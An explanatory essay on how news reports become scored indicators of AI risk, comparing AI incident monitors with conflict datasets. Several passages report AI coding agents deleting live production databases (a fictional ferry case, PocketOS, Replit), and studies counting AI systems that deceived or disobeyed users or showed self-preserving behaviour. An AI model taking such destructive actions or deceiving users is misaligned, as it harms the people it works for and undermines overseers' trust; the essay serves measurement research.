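# Turning News Events into Scored Indicators of AI Risk

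## What an event-coded indicator is

An event-coded indicator is a number that researchers derive from written accounts of individual events. They collect the accounts, usually from the news, select those that describe the kind of event they want to track, label each one, often score it for severity, and total the results by month or year. Political scientists have built such indicators for war, protest and diplomacy for more than half a century. Several organisations now build them for the harms and dangers of artificial intelligence, and most show an upward trend. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of cases in which AI did harm or nearly did, editors logged 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

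An event is an occurrence, bounded in time and place, that a dataset records as a single entry. A codebook is the set of written rules for what counts as an event and which label or score it gets. A coder is the person or program that applies those rules. A construct is the concept researchers want to measure, such as democracy or AI risk. They can't observe it directly, so they use indicators, which are observable quantities that serve as evidence about it. They sometimes combine several indicators or scores into one number, called an index.

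### One news report, from newsroom to chart

Errors can enter at every step of turning events into a chart. Demarest and Langer's Total Event Error framework describes these errors for datasets on armed conflict, from a newsroom's choice of stories through data collection to the final analysis. The same steps apply to AI, as an invented case illustrates.

Suppose a trade news site publishes a short item on a Tuesday in March about Tarn Ferries, a fictional operator of island ferries. An engineer at the company had asked an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to tidy a test copy of the booking system. The agent deleted the live database instead. The item reports 4,000 lost reservations and quotes the engineer calling the records "gone". On Thursday the company's hosting provider restores nearly all of them, but the site does not publish a follow-up.

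The first filter is coverage, because an event can't be coded unless someone has written about it. Schrodt (2015), in *Event data in forecasting models*, considers this probably the biggest filter in the process. A reporter has to hear of the incident and an editor has to think readers will care. The reporting probability is the chance that an event of a given kind is noticed, published and captured by the dataset. Schrodt gives a formula for the publishing part. If source *i* has probability *pᵢ* of producing at least one text about an incident, the chance that any text exists is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*). If each outlet has a 10% chance of covering Tarn, the chance of any coverage is 27% with three outlets and 96% with thirty. The formula treats newsrooms as independent, but they copy one another. Still, if publishers hire more AI reporters, the dataset grows, even if agents delete the same number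 of databases as before.

A low reporting probability distorts a trend mainly when it changes over time or differs between events, and it does both. Oliver and Myers, in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, compared local newspapers with police records of 382 public events in a small US city over one year. The papers had covered 32% of them, and they favoured events that were large, involved conflict, had business sponsors or took place in central locations. This causes selection bias, which is error that arises because recorded events differ systematically from unrecorded ones. Reports of real database deletions probably have the same bias. In 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin described in a series of social media posts how a coding agent from the company Replit had wiped a live company database, which led to a report in Fortune (2025). If a business owner with no following restores a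 backup and tells no one, there is no news report to code.

A monitor then has to decide whether to include the Tarn item. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an automated news monitor called AIM that uses two definitions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. It is unclear whether a booking database counts as property, and whether losing it is a harm or only a hazard if the provider restores it in two days. Someone could also argue that the ferry is critical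 infrastructure, because it may be an island's only link to the mainland.

At this point, a coder or program can flag the wrong items or miss true ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that are flagged. Schrodt (2012), in *Precedents, Progress and Prospects in Political Event Data*, recalls that a search for news about Jordan, the country, returned many basketball stories because it covered the peak of Michael Jordan's career. Retrospectives are harder to catch. A program that reads literally may code a Second World War commemoration as new fighting between the United States, Germany and Japan, since the article carries a current date. An anniversary article about Tarn next March could be miscoded in the same way.

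The same event can also be reported more than once. By Friday two newspapers have reprinted the Tarn item and a news agency has written its own version, and ten days later a magazine interviews the engineer, which makes five texts about one event. A common remedy in automated conflict data, the One-A-Day filter, collapses repeated mentions on the same day into one. Schrodt points out that if the program mislabels some of the texts, the filter counts them as distinct events and keeps them. AIM attaches new articles to an event for four days, and OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to become separate events, so the magazine interview could well give Tarn a second entry.

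The opposite error, merging separate events, also occurs. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a single AIM entry for deletions that multiple developers reported. How much these errors matter depends on how the data are used. Schrodt thinks duplicates may even help a forecaster, because editors repeat what they consider important. But duplicates are a serious problem for anyone measuring a trend over many years, because the amount of duplication changes. Reuters, for instance, went through an organisational crisis between 1998 and 2002 and published far fewer reports.

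Next a coder labels the event, and different coders may choose different labels. One files Tarn under "malfunction", another under "agent exceeded its instructions". Reliability is how far repeated or independent coding of the same material gives the same result, and researchers usually report it as an agreement statistic. Two incident databases differ, for example, on a real event from April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* is dated 24 April and labelled "lack of capability or robustness". AIM's counterpart, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April and lists economic and reputational harm. Poor reliability is only part of the explanation, since the two projects use different codebooks and may date different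 things, one the deletion and the other the coverage. An analyst who pooled the two databases and matched entries by date would count PocketOS twice.

Scoring adds a judgement of degree. Suppose the codebook gives 2 points for a disruption that the victim reverses within a week and 4 for a permanent loss. A coder who has only Tuesday's article would give Tarn a 4, but one who also has Thursday's facts would give it a 2. PocketOS had the same history. The AIID editors recorded that the hosting company Railway helped recover data, while AIM's summary lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. AIM's software writes the summary and labels when it adds an entry, so later good news tends to be left out.

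Cut-off points make small differences in scoring matter more. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used a language model to rate social media posts about AI systems that deceived or disobeyed their users, and counted only cases that scored at least 5 out of 9. Of the 698 incidents that passed, 516 scored exactly 5. A grader one point stricter would have removed almost three quarters of the dataset.

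Aggregation combines event scores into a time series. If the monitor records 40 events in March with an average severity of 3.0, and 50 events in April with an average of 2.2, the count rises by a quarter, but the summed severity falls from 120 to 110 and the average falls by more than a quarter. All three summaries are accurate, and a publisher could print any of them under the title "AI risk". Whether that title fits is a matter of construct validity, which is how far a score measures the construct it is named after. Taylor (2013), in *Data Quality for Measuring Political Protest and Government Change*, distinguishes reliability, which takes disciplined, accurate work, from validity, which depends on whether the concepts and coding rules can withstand counterarguments. A hundred coders might all give Tarn the same score, and the score could still be poor evidence that AI is escaping human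 control. The agent may have ignored an instruction, or the engineer may have given it the wrong password.

Each published chart is a vintage, a dated version of the series as it stood at publication, and later vintages differ. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) includes a warning that the AIID counts keep changing, even for past years. If reports of March events are still arriving in May, the March figure in an April chart is too low, and comparing it with older, more complete months is misleading.

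Published figures are also news. Eastern Eye reported that the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, had recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice the June number. AIM then turned a news story about that count into an entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), whose "event" is another monitor's monthly total.

### Three older traditions

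Conflict researchers distinguish event data from structural data, as *A Guide to Event Data* (2017) explains. Event data describe what someone did on a particular day, while structural data describe slow-moving features of a country, such as its national income.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored the early work on event data in the 1970s because it wanted forecasts of international conflict. Human coders for Charles McClelland's World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) and Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB) turned press reports into short records of a date, an actor, a target and a type of action. Software took over much of this coding from the 1990s, and researchers designed a new list of action types, CAMEO, for software to apply. DARPA funded event data again in 2007 through the Integrated Conflict Early Warning System, whose contractors collected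 6.5 million news stories about the Pacific region alone.

Other projects cover narrower subjects and record more detail about each event. Two examples are ACLED, which covers political violence and protest, and UCDP GED, the georeferenced event dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden. Both rely on human coders who record where violence happened and how many people died, though they define an event differently. Academics, governments and aid agencies use both. Many datasets of this generation begin around 1990 because, according to Schrodt, that is when news text became readily available from the large commercial archives.

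Democracy indices rate each country year by year, using informed judgement. In the Polity project, researchers read constitutions and histories and placed each state on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy) for years going back to 1800. Freedom House, an advocacy organisation in Washington, has its analysts and outside advisers score political rights and civil liberties every year. It then sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free, which journalists and aid officials often quote. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg and intended mainly for researchers, sends detailed questions to thousands of country experts. V-Dem's statisticians treat the true level of, say, press freedom as a latent variable, meaning one that cannot be observed directly, and estimate it from the experts' ratings.

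Early-warning systems give decision-makers a forecast or an alert. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars with US government funding, used mostly structural data to estimate which countries faced civil war or collapse. ViEWS, a project of Scandinavian peace researchers, uses both structural and event data to issue monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict.

Intelligence services use a version that relies more on judgement, called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the signs they would expect before an attack, then watch for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts this method to AI systems that escape human control. It names seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and reserves the word "indication" for documented evidence that one of these has occurred.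 The indicators are therefore types of behaviour, and they don't need to be quantified.

### The AI monitors and the question they raise

Five AI monitors borrow from these traditions. Since 2020, human editors at AIID have reviewed incident reports before adding them. AIM uses language models to find and label incidents and hazards in world news every day. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts cases in which users post evidence online that an AI system deceived or disobeyed them. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, grades the danger of losing control of AI from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (corrective measures no longer work). The AI Safety Clock of IMD, a Swiss business school, expresses the risk of uncontrolled artificial general intelligence as minutes to midnight, based on news feeds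 and expert opinion.

AIID, AIM and the Observatory are event datasets, though they aren't called that. IST runs a warning system. The Clock is closest to an expert-coded index, but it covers the whole world instead of a single country.

Nearly all of these indicators' readings have moved in the same direction. Stanford HAI reports that monthly entries in AIM peaked at 435 in January 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigned Level 2 to a group of incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* first put the Clock at 29 minutes to midnight, and IMD (2026) moved it to 18 in March 2026.

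A rise in the published line may reflect more harm. It may also reflect more exposure, meaning more use of or contact with AI systems and so more opportunities for harm, in which case each hour with an AI system could be as safe as before or safer. Other possible causes are a higher probability that events are reported, a looser codebook, or more duplicates left in the count.

The people who run the monitors know that media coverage partly explains their counts. According to its documentation, the AI Incident Database should be treated as representative of "public incidents". OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* interprets the series from OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) as patterns of media coverage. AIM's front page also notes that incidents seem to get more media attention than they used to, but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

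Shaffer Shane and colleagues made a similar comparison and got a different result. Their incidents grew 4.9-fold over five months, while the larger pool of posts that passed a loose first screening for such behaviour grew only 1.7-fold. More talk about AI alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But both comparisons adjust only for how much people talk about AI, not for how much they use it. If far more people were running coding agents in March 2026 than in October 2025, incidents could have multiplied without any agent becoming more likely to misbehave.

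## What news-based data miss

To judge how much of the rise in AI incident counts comes from better reporting, an analyst needs to know what share of incidents goes unreported and whether that share is changing. Nobody appears to have measured the unreported share for AI. Conflict researchers have measured it for several wars by comparing news-based datasets with records that armies, police forces and human rights groups kept for their own purposes.

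### From event to entry

After a witness reaches a reporter and an editor accepts the story, the event enters a news-based dataset only if the dataset's builders follow that outlet and their search finds the article.

Finding witnesses is difficult in civil wars because much of the fighting takes place in the countryside, where communications are poor and violence keeps reporters away. Research on newsworthiness goes back to a 1965 study by Galtung and Ruge of how Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve factors that make a foreign event news, including its size and the involvement of elites. Later studies found that protests are more likely to be covered if the organisers employ professional publicists. According to *Peering through the Kaleidoscope* (Behlendorf, Belur and Kumar, 2016), reporters are also more likely to cover attacks in cities and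 near a news agency. A researcher who overlooks this may conclude that political violence consists mainly of deadly attacks in urban areas.

An outlet's politics and location also affect which events it reports. Several studies found that conservative newspapers underreported violent demonstrations to avoid encouraging imitators. *Filtering revolution* (Baum and Zhukov, 2015) studied international newspaper coverage of the Libyan civil war. Papers in non-democracies tended to ignore government atrocities and over-report rebel atrocities, while papers in democracies had the opposite bias.

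The choice of outlets can greatly affect how many events are counted. *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets* (Demarest and Langer, 2019) collects comparisons in which international news sources contained only 1.5–5% as many protests and riots as national ones, and about a quarter as many lethal events. Even with the right outlets, researchers may not read everything. One study of protest in four Western European countries between 1975 and 1989 used only the Monday edition of one newspaper per country. Articles found through online searches may also be inaccessible. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found 178,172 links to AI articles on established news sites but could download only 17.5% of them. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

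The Total Event Error framework classifies these problems. Demarest and Langer adapted it from survey research because selecting events from the news resembles selecting people to interview. In an error of representation, a dataset omits a real event or includes one that doesn't belong. In an error of measurement, it includes the event but records the wrong date, place or death toll. Either can be systematic, which is bias, or random, which is unreliability. Random omissions make a count less precise, while systematic ones make it misleading in a way that collecting more data by the same method doesn't correct.

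The framework then follows the researcher's steps: choosing outlets, choosing reports, writing the codebook, coding, comparing the result with non-media records, and adjusting the data. Most missing events are lost in the first two steps, though coders also overlook small events more often than big ones. Researchers compare and adjust to correct for these omissions, but this can add errors, since police files have gaps and a correction that suits one country may not suit another.

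### The news and the military log in Afghanistan

Afghanistan has provided an unusually good test of news-based data, because American and coalition forces kept a detailed log of incidents there and WikiLeaks published a copy. Soldiers recorded locations by GPS and did not write the log for the public, though they may have misreported whom they killed. The political scientist Nils Weidmann has compared the log with news-based data in three studies.

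*The higher the better?* (Weidmann 2013) compared records of deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops in Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009. The news-based ACLED dataset had 2,568 clashes and the military log had 3,559. Weidmann then checked whether the two datasets recorded any violence in the same places and periods. By province and month they agreed fairly well, differing on only 124 of 816 province-months, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation fell to 0.29 by district and week, and to 0.15 for squares of about 20 km over three days. News-based data could therefore identify the worst provinces and still be a poor guide to where fighting took place in a given week. AI monitors probably face a similar limit. A yearly total for all harms is more likely to be reliable than a weekly series for one kind of failure in one country.

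Another comparison tested the accuracy of what the news did report. Weidmann's summary for Good Authority, a political science website, covers 1,077 events matched between UCDP's news-based data and the military log. Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the military ones, and the errors were larger in thinly populated areas. The casualty numbers agreed in about half the cases. In the others, the media did not systematically exaggerate or understate them, so errors in the casualty numbers were mostly random.

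But a matched pair exists only if the event reached the news, and most did not. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016), Weidmann checked which attacks in the military log, which contains almost all insurgent attacks, had appeared in international news. Only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in 2008 had appeared. Attacks in areas with mobile-phone coverage were more likely to be reported.

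This was a problem for researchers who had used news-based data to ask whether phones cause violence. Phones could plausibly do so, for instance by helping insurgents coordinate, and in the news-based data, areas with phone coverage did have more attacks. In a 2015 summary for the journal's website, Weidmann wrote that the military data would lead readers to conclude that phones had no effect. The published article's abstract is more cautious and attributes the apparent effect "partly" to higher reporting rates.

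Weidmann also proposed a test for researchers who have no military log. Reporters will cover an attack that kills 20 people whether or not the area has a phone signal, so an effect that comes from reporting should shrink as the analyst moves from minor attacks to severe ones. The effect did shrink when Weidmann applied the test to a 2013 study by Pierskalla and Hollenbach, who had linked phone coverage to violence in Africa. They disagreed, and in the appendix to their reply they sorted the events by severity in other ways and described the results as "not suggestive of reporting bias". The African case is harder to settle than the Afghan one because the test is indirect and its result can depend on how the analyst ranks events with similar death tolls.

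An AI monitor could easily run the same test. If its count of deaths and large financial losses stays flat while its count of embarrassing chatbot replies rises, better reporting is a likely explanation, though minor failures may also have become more common.

### Deaths missing from events that were reported

The Afghan studies cover only one country. For *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed the people who code UCDP's data to get an estimate for the whole dataset. According to a 2024 preprint of the study, thirteen coders filled in a questionnaire in May and June 2023. For recorded death tolls, such as 13, they estimated how likely the true number was to fall in each of several ranges. The researchers then fitted probability distributions to the answers.

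The coders believed that UCDP's figures were usually too low, especially for small events. The fitted average is about two deaths where UCDP records one, and about 130 where it records 100. The recorded numbers become slightly too high on average only above roughly 23,000 deaths. Much of the gap comes from deliberate caution, since coders often know of further deaths but lack evidence that meets the project's rules. For example, if an article reports only that "many" people died, the coder enters three.

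The undercount also differs between wars. For 2020–2022, Vesco and colleagues estimated a death toll in Syria almost 60% above UCDP's, while their central estimate for Ethiopia was close to UCDP's. The gap was larger in Syria, even though the coders considered information from Syria good and information from Ethiopia bad, because the Syrian war consisted of many small events, whereas a single entry accounted for 75,340 of Ethiopia's recorded deaths. Poor information in Ethiopia instead made the estimate very uncertain, with about a 10% chance that UCDP's count was at least 10,000 too low and about the same chance that it was at least 10,000 too high. So if a war changes from large battles to scattered killings, its recorded death toll will fall by more than the true one, even if reporters work exactly as before.

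These are the opinions of 13 people about their own project's data, and they cover only reported events. The coders could not know how many people died in events that no source reported. Household surveys can find some of those deaths. IHME's *Fifty years of violent war deaths from Vietnam to Bosnia* describes a study in which surveys implied 36,000 war deaths a year in 13 countries between 1995 and 2002. Media reports and similar sources gave a third of that.

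### When a bias distorts a trend

A dataset that misses most events can still show a trend correctly. Let *N* be the true number of events in a year and *p* the reporting probability, so that the dataset contains about *R* = *pN* events. Growth from year 1 to year 2 is then

*R*₂/*R*₁ = (*p*₂/*p*₁) × (*N*₂/*N*₁).

If *p*, the share of events the dataset catches, is the same in both years, it cancels out of the ratio of the two counts. A dataset that catches 28.5% of attacks every year will correctly show a doubling in attacks, though it will understate the absolute increase. But if *p* rises from 20% to 30% while the number of events stays at 1,000 a year, the count goes from 200 to 300, a 50% increase that comes entirely from reporting.

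An event is counted only if it passes all four filters (witness, editor, source list and search), so small changes in them compound. If each filter lets through a 10% larger share of events than before, the count grows by 46%, since 1.1⁴ is about 1.46.

A changing mix of events distorts the count even if *p* is constant for each type. Suppose reporters cover 90% of severe events and 10% of minor ones. A year with 100 severe and 900 minor events yields 180 entries, and a year with 200 severe and 800 minor events yields 260. The count rises by 44%, although the true total is 1,000 in both years.

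Reporting changes during real conflicts. A 2015 study of Syria by Price and colleagues, reviewed by Vesco and colleagues, found that records of killings were more complete in some places and periods than in others. For example, human rights groups were more active in areas that one side controlled. A rise in recorded killings could therefore mean that more people were documenting them.

Bias misleads most when it is correlated with the explanatory variable, the factor whose effect the analyst wants to estimate. Phones appeared to cause violence in Afghanistan because the attacks that reporters missed were concentrated in areas without a signal. If reporters had missed attacks at random, the data would have been less precise but would not have shown this false effect. For AI, the corresponding factor is how much it is used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI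 agents, points out that public attention to AI brings in more incident reports, which creates a spurious link between incidents and growing use. It also predicts that journalists will lose interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine, which would lower the count. Both effects are plausible, so an analyst can't assume that today's AI counts exaggerate the trend.

### Remedies and what they assume

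Monitors can miss fewer events by reading more outlets, especially local ones. District newspapers in Indonesia recorded more violent incidents than provincial papers, and a dataset from Pakistan's national press contained more political violence than datasets from an international news archive. But politicians may own local papers, or the state may control them, and Demarest and Langer found little research on how much this matters. Adding outlets can also distort a trend. If a monitor adds 50 local papers in 2026 without searching their back issues, its count will jump that year.

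A fixed list of sources prevents that jump, but analysts must still assume that the outlets on it keep covering the subject as heavily as before. To adjust for changes in coverage, Hendrix and Salehyan proposed that analysts of conflict data control for the number of non-conflict news reports about a country. AIM's comparison of incidents with all AI news is a rough equivalent. A fixed list also becomes less useful over time, because outlets close and new kinds of harm may first be reported by outlets that aren't on it.

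Capture-recapture estimation tries to calculate how many events are missing. Biologists use it to count fish: they mark a catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. With events, two lists take the place of the two catches. Suppose list A contains 60 AI incidents, list B contains 40, and 20 are on both. List A contains half of B's incidents, so it has presumably caught about half of all incidents, which makes the total 120. In general the estimate is

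*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *m*,

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of matches. The lists together contain 80 different incidents, so about 40 are on neither.

This calculation assumes that both lists cover the same kind of event over the same period and that the analyst matches their entries correctly. If the analyst recognises only 15 of the 20 matches, the estimate rises from 120 to 160. The calculation also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on A is no more likely than any other to be on B. News outlets routinely violate this assumption because they copy one another and prefer the same dramatic stories. If this raises the number of matches to 30 while the lists stay the same length, the estimate falls to 80, and only 10 incidents appear to be missing. An analyst should therefore treat the result as a minimum when sources copy each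 other.

Hendrix and Salehyan applied the method to the Social Conflict in Africa Database, which has recorded since 2012 whether each event appeared in Associated Press reports, Agence France-Presse reports or both. Demarest and Langer note that most datasets name one source for an event without recording which others reported it, so nobody can calculate the overlap. Researchers can build richer models when they have more than two lists. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems and identifies which of them recorded each fatal incident. It divides incidents into groups and estimates how many incidents in each group went unrecorded and how many people died in them.

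The method would be less useful with today's AI databases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 9,705 articles from three of them, all of which contain only incidents that public news media reported. Comparing these lists could help estimate how many newsworthy incidents each one missed, but it could not reveal harms that no journalist would ever write about, because those would not appear on any list. Finding those harms would require at least one list from another source, such as hospital reports or insurance claims.

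The most direct way to check what news-based data miss is to compare them with administrative records. Demarest and Langer cite a review finding that a single newspaper usually covers no more than 20–40% of the protests in police records. Such comparisons assume that the other record is better than the news, but sometimes neither is good. Human rights groups' documents, newspapers and interviews each gave a different picture of state violence in Guatemala. Spagat and Mack, in *Estimating War Deaths*, discuss two surveys of violent deaths after the 2003 invasion of Iraq that produced estimates of 601,000 and 151,000.

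Some researchers compare news reports with another source once, then use the result to calculate weights for correcting other data. Hug and Wisler did this with local newspapers and police records from four Swiss cities. Such weights are valid only if newspapers elsewhere, or in other years, select events in the same way. Ortiz and colleagues objected that if they don't, the correction can increase the bias.

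AI companies and regulators hold records that could be used to check news-based data, but these records have problems too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses company figures such as the number of banned accounts, but acknowledges that they rise when a company invests in detection and that they mix harms that occurred with harms the company prevented. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks companies disclosed in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When a filing did not cover an incident, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging near misses, which are failures caught before they do harm. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting them, but the systems in healthcare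 AI and content moderation are less standardised.

If no good comparison exists, an analyst can at least calculate bounds, meaning the lowest and highest true values that fit the data. *Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests this for AI incidents and notes that the bounds widen as the unreported share grows. They can be very wide. Suppose recorded incidents double from 100 to 200, and analysts know only that between 20% and 40% of incidents are recorded each year. The true number was then between 250 and 500 in the first year and between 500 and 1,000 in the second, so it may have stayed at 500 or quadrupled from 250 to 1,000.

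### How the press covers AI

No record like the Afghan military log exists for AI, so researchers can describe which AI risks the press writes about, but they can't compare that coverage directly with the harm that occurs.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries about negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model sorted the effects into categories. About half the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. These percentages are approximate because the model often chose a different category from the human coders. Its F1 score, which combines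 precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.60.

The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues covered the same period with different categories and a more accurate classifier (0.90). Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about AI's negative effects, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Malicious use appeared in 38.6% of Australian articles and 31.1% of American ones. Risks from people's interaction with AI, such as over-reliance and loss of autonomy, received the least coverage in all six countries, appearing in 9.3% of articles overall. If a monitor replaced some American sources with Indian or Israeli ones, its mix of harms would change even if AI systems behaved as before.

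An outlet's political leaning made a difference of similar size. Among American outlets, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.7% from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, so their figures are less certain. The two groups also covered different events within the same category. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. In the 27-country sample, Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from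 left-leaning ones.

These percentages don't show whether the press covers a risk too much or too little. Environmental harm, for example, might deserve more or less than its 1.9% of coverage. The evidence on how much coverage a risk deserves is weaker and comes mainly from people who compile or study incidents.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel that begins with attribution, because someone has to recognise a harm as an AI failure before anyone can report it as one. An incident is likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. One example is a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. The paper contrasts this with a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.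 No victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

According to *Whose Risks Count?*, media-based databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking firms and other organisations that develop or use AI. Among companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, only Alphabet is linked to more incidents than OpenAI. These companies also have many more users than most competitors, so the counts alone can't show how much of the difference comes from press attention.

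Slow harms are probably the largest gap in news-based data. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three public repositories. Every account came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from a child. According to the paper, emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct event that anyone can report. If millions of teenagers gradually became dependent on chatbots, a monitor that counts dated events might record nothing until a family sued.

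## Deciding what counts as one event

Even when reporters cover an event well, a dataset's rules determine whether it becomes one entry, several or none. In 2023 Roudabeh Kishi, Andrew Linke and ACLED's founder, Clionadh Raleigh, published a comparison of four conflict datasets. They wrote that ACLED had recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021 and ranked it the most dangerous place in the world for civilians, while UCDP GED had recorded 28 civilian deaths there.

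### Civilian deaths in Mexico

The two projects set out to count different things. ACLED counts political violence, which ACLED's *Gang Violence* defines as a group's use of force for a political purpose or with distinct political effects, so ordinary crime is left out. Cartels may want only money and still destroy public order, so ACLED decides country by country whether gang violence is serious enough to count as political, and in Mexico it does. News reports there often don't name the gang. If a gang was still fairly clearly responsible, ACLED records the attacker as "Unidentified Gang". ACLED has no minimum death toll, and over half of the political violence events it recorded worldwide in 2021 had no reported deaths.

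UCDP defines an event as an individual incident of lethal violence at a given time and place. It sorts these events into three categories that don't overlap, which Öberg describes in *Measurement Sophistry* (2025). State-based conflict is fighting over government or territory that involves at least one government. Non-state conflict is fighting between organised groups such as militias, clans or cartels. One-sided violence is the deliberate killing of unarmed civilians by an organised actor. Each category has a threshold of 25 deaths in a calendar year. Only state-based conflict requires a stated political disagreement, so cartel wars can count as non-state conflict without one.

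The comparison's 28 deaths were only those that UCDP had classed as one-sided violence. If two cartels fight in a street and kill a passer-by, UCDP files the death under non-state conflict, so it isn't among the 28. Across both categories, UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico in 2021. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and listed the rest as unknown because coders could not tell from its sources.

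UCDP's data therefore allow for anywhere from 110 to more than 18,000 civilian deaths, a range that includes ACLED's 6,739. ACLED has about 60 times as many identified civilian deaths as UCDP but less than half as many violent deaths overall (about 8,320, which Öberg calculates from a percentage in the comparison). Which dataset has the higher count thus depends on which deaths an analyst compares. Much of the civilian gap comes from how coders treat victims whom the sources don't clearly identify.

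### What each side of the dispute established

Raleigh, Kishi and Linke blamed the Mexican gap on UCDP's definitions. Journalists in Mexico avoid naming gangs because doing so can get them killed, and a dataset that requires a named perpetrator would miss killings reported without one. This can't be the main explanation, since UCDP recorded more deaths than ACLED overall. They also wrote that Kenya's Pokot militias were missing from UCDP's data, but Öberg found nine conflicts in the data between the Pokot and other ethnic groups, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED had.

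Some of their other examples are stronger. Assassins killed at least four mayors in Madagascar in 2020, but UCDP's data omits these deaths because they fall below its threshold. Öberg exempts this case from the charge of inaccuracy. In the Philippines that year, ACLED recorded 1,496 deaths and UCDP recorded 374. Raleigh, Kishi and Linke attribute the difference to killings in the government's war on drugs, which ACLED includes. Anyone who used UCDP's data to measure the general danger to Filipinos would have missed most of that violence.

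Öberg does not consider such omissions errors, because a dataset's validity can be judged only against what its makers set out to measure. UCDP's founders wanted to study wars and massacres, and adding every political killing would make the data worse for that purpose.

The two sides also disagree about whether definitions should change over time. Raleigh, Kishi and Linke argue that a fixed definition leaves new forms of violence out of the data. Öberg replies that nobody can measure a trend if the definition keeps changing. Öberg has the better argument for trend lines, but AI monitors do face the problem that Raleigh and colleagues raise. In 2020, for example, no company had a coding agent that could delete its database. A monitor can answer both objections by leaving its original series unchanged and starting a separate one for the new kind of event.

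Neither side is neutral. Raleigh, Kishi and Linke used ACLED as the baseline, which can show that the datasets differ but not which is more accurate. Öberg directs UCDP and published the reply in UCDP's own series. The journal that had published the comparison rejected the reply, although Öberg reports that both reviewers recommended publication. Öberg and Yilmaz (2025) re-examined the same cases in *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, published in a different journal. They concluded that the main causes of the differences were auxiliary coding rules, standards for evaluating sources, and misrepresentation of UCDP's data in the original article, rather than sourcing or inclusion thresholds. If they are right, users have to read a dataset's minor rules as well as its headline definition to judge it.

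Kristine Eck, also at Uppsala, had already compared the two datasets in 2012. She found uneven quality control in ACLED, but only ACLED covered events without deaths. Ten years later, Eck and Mihai Croicu compared ACLED with peacekeepers' records from Darfur. According to Öberg, no troop movement appeared in both.

### How AIM turns articles into entries

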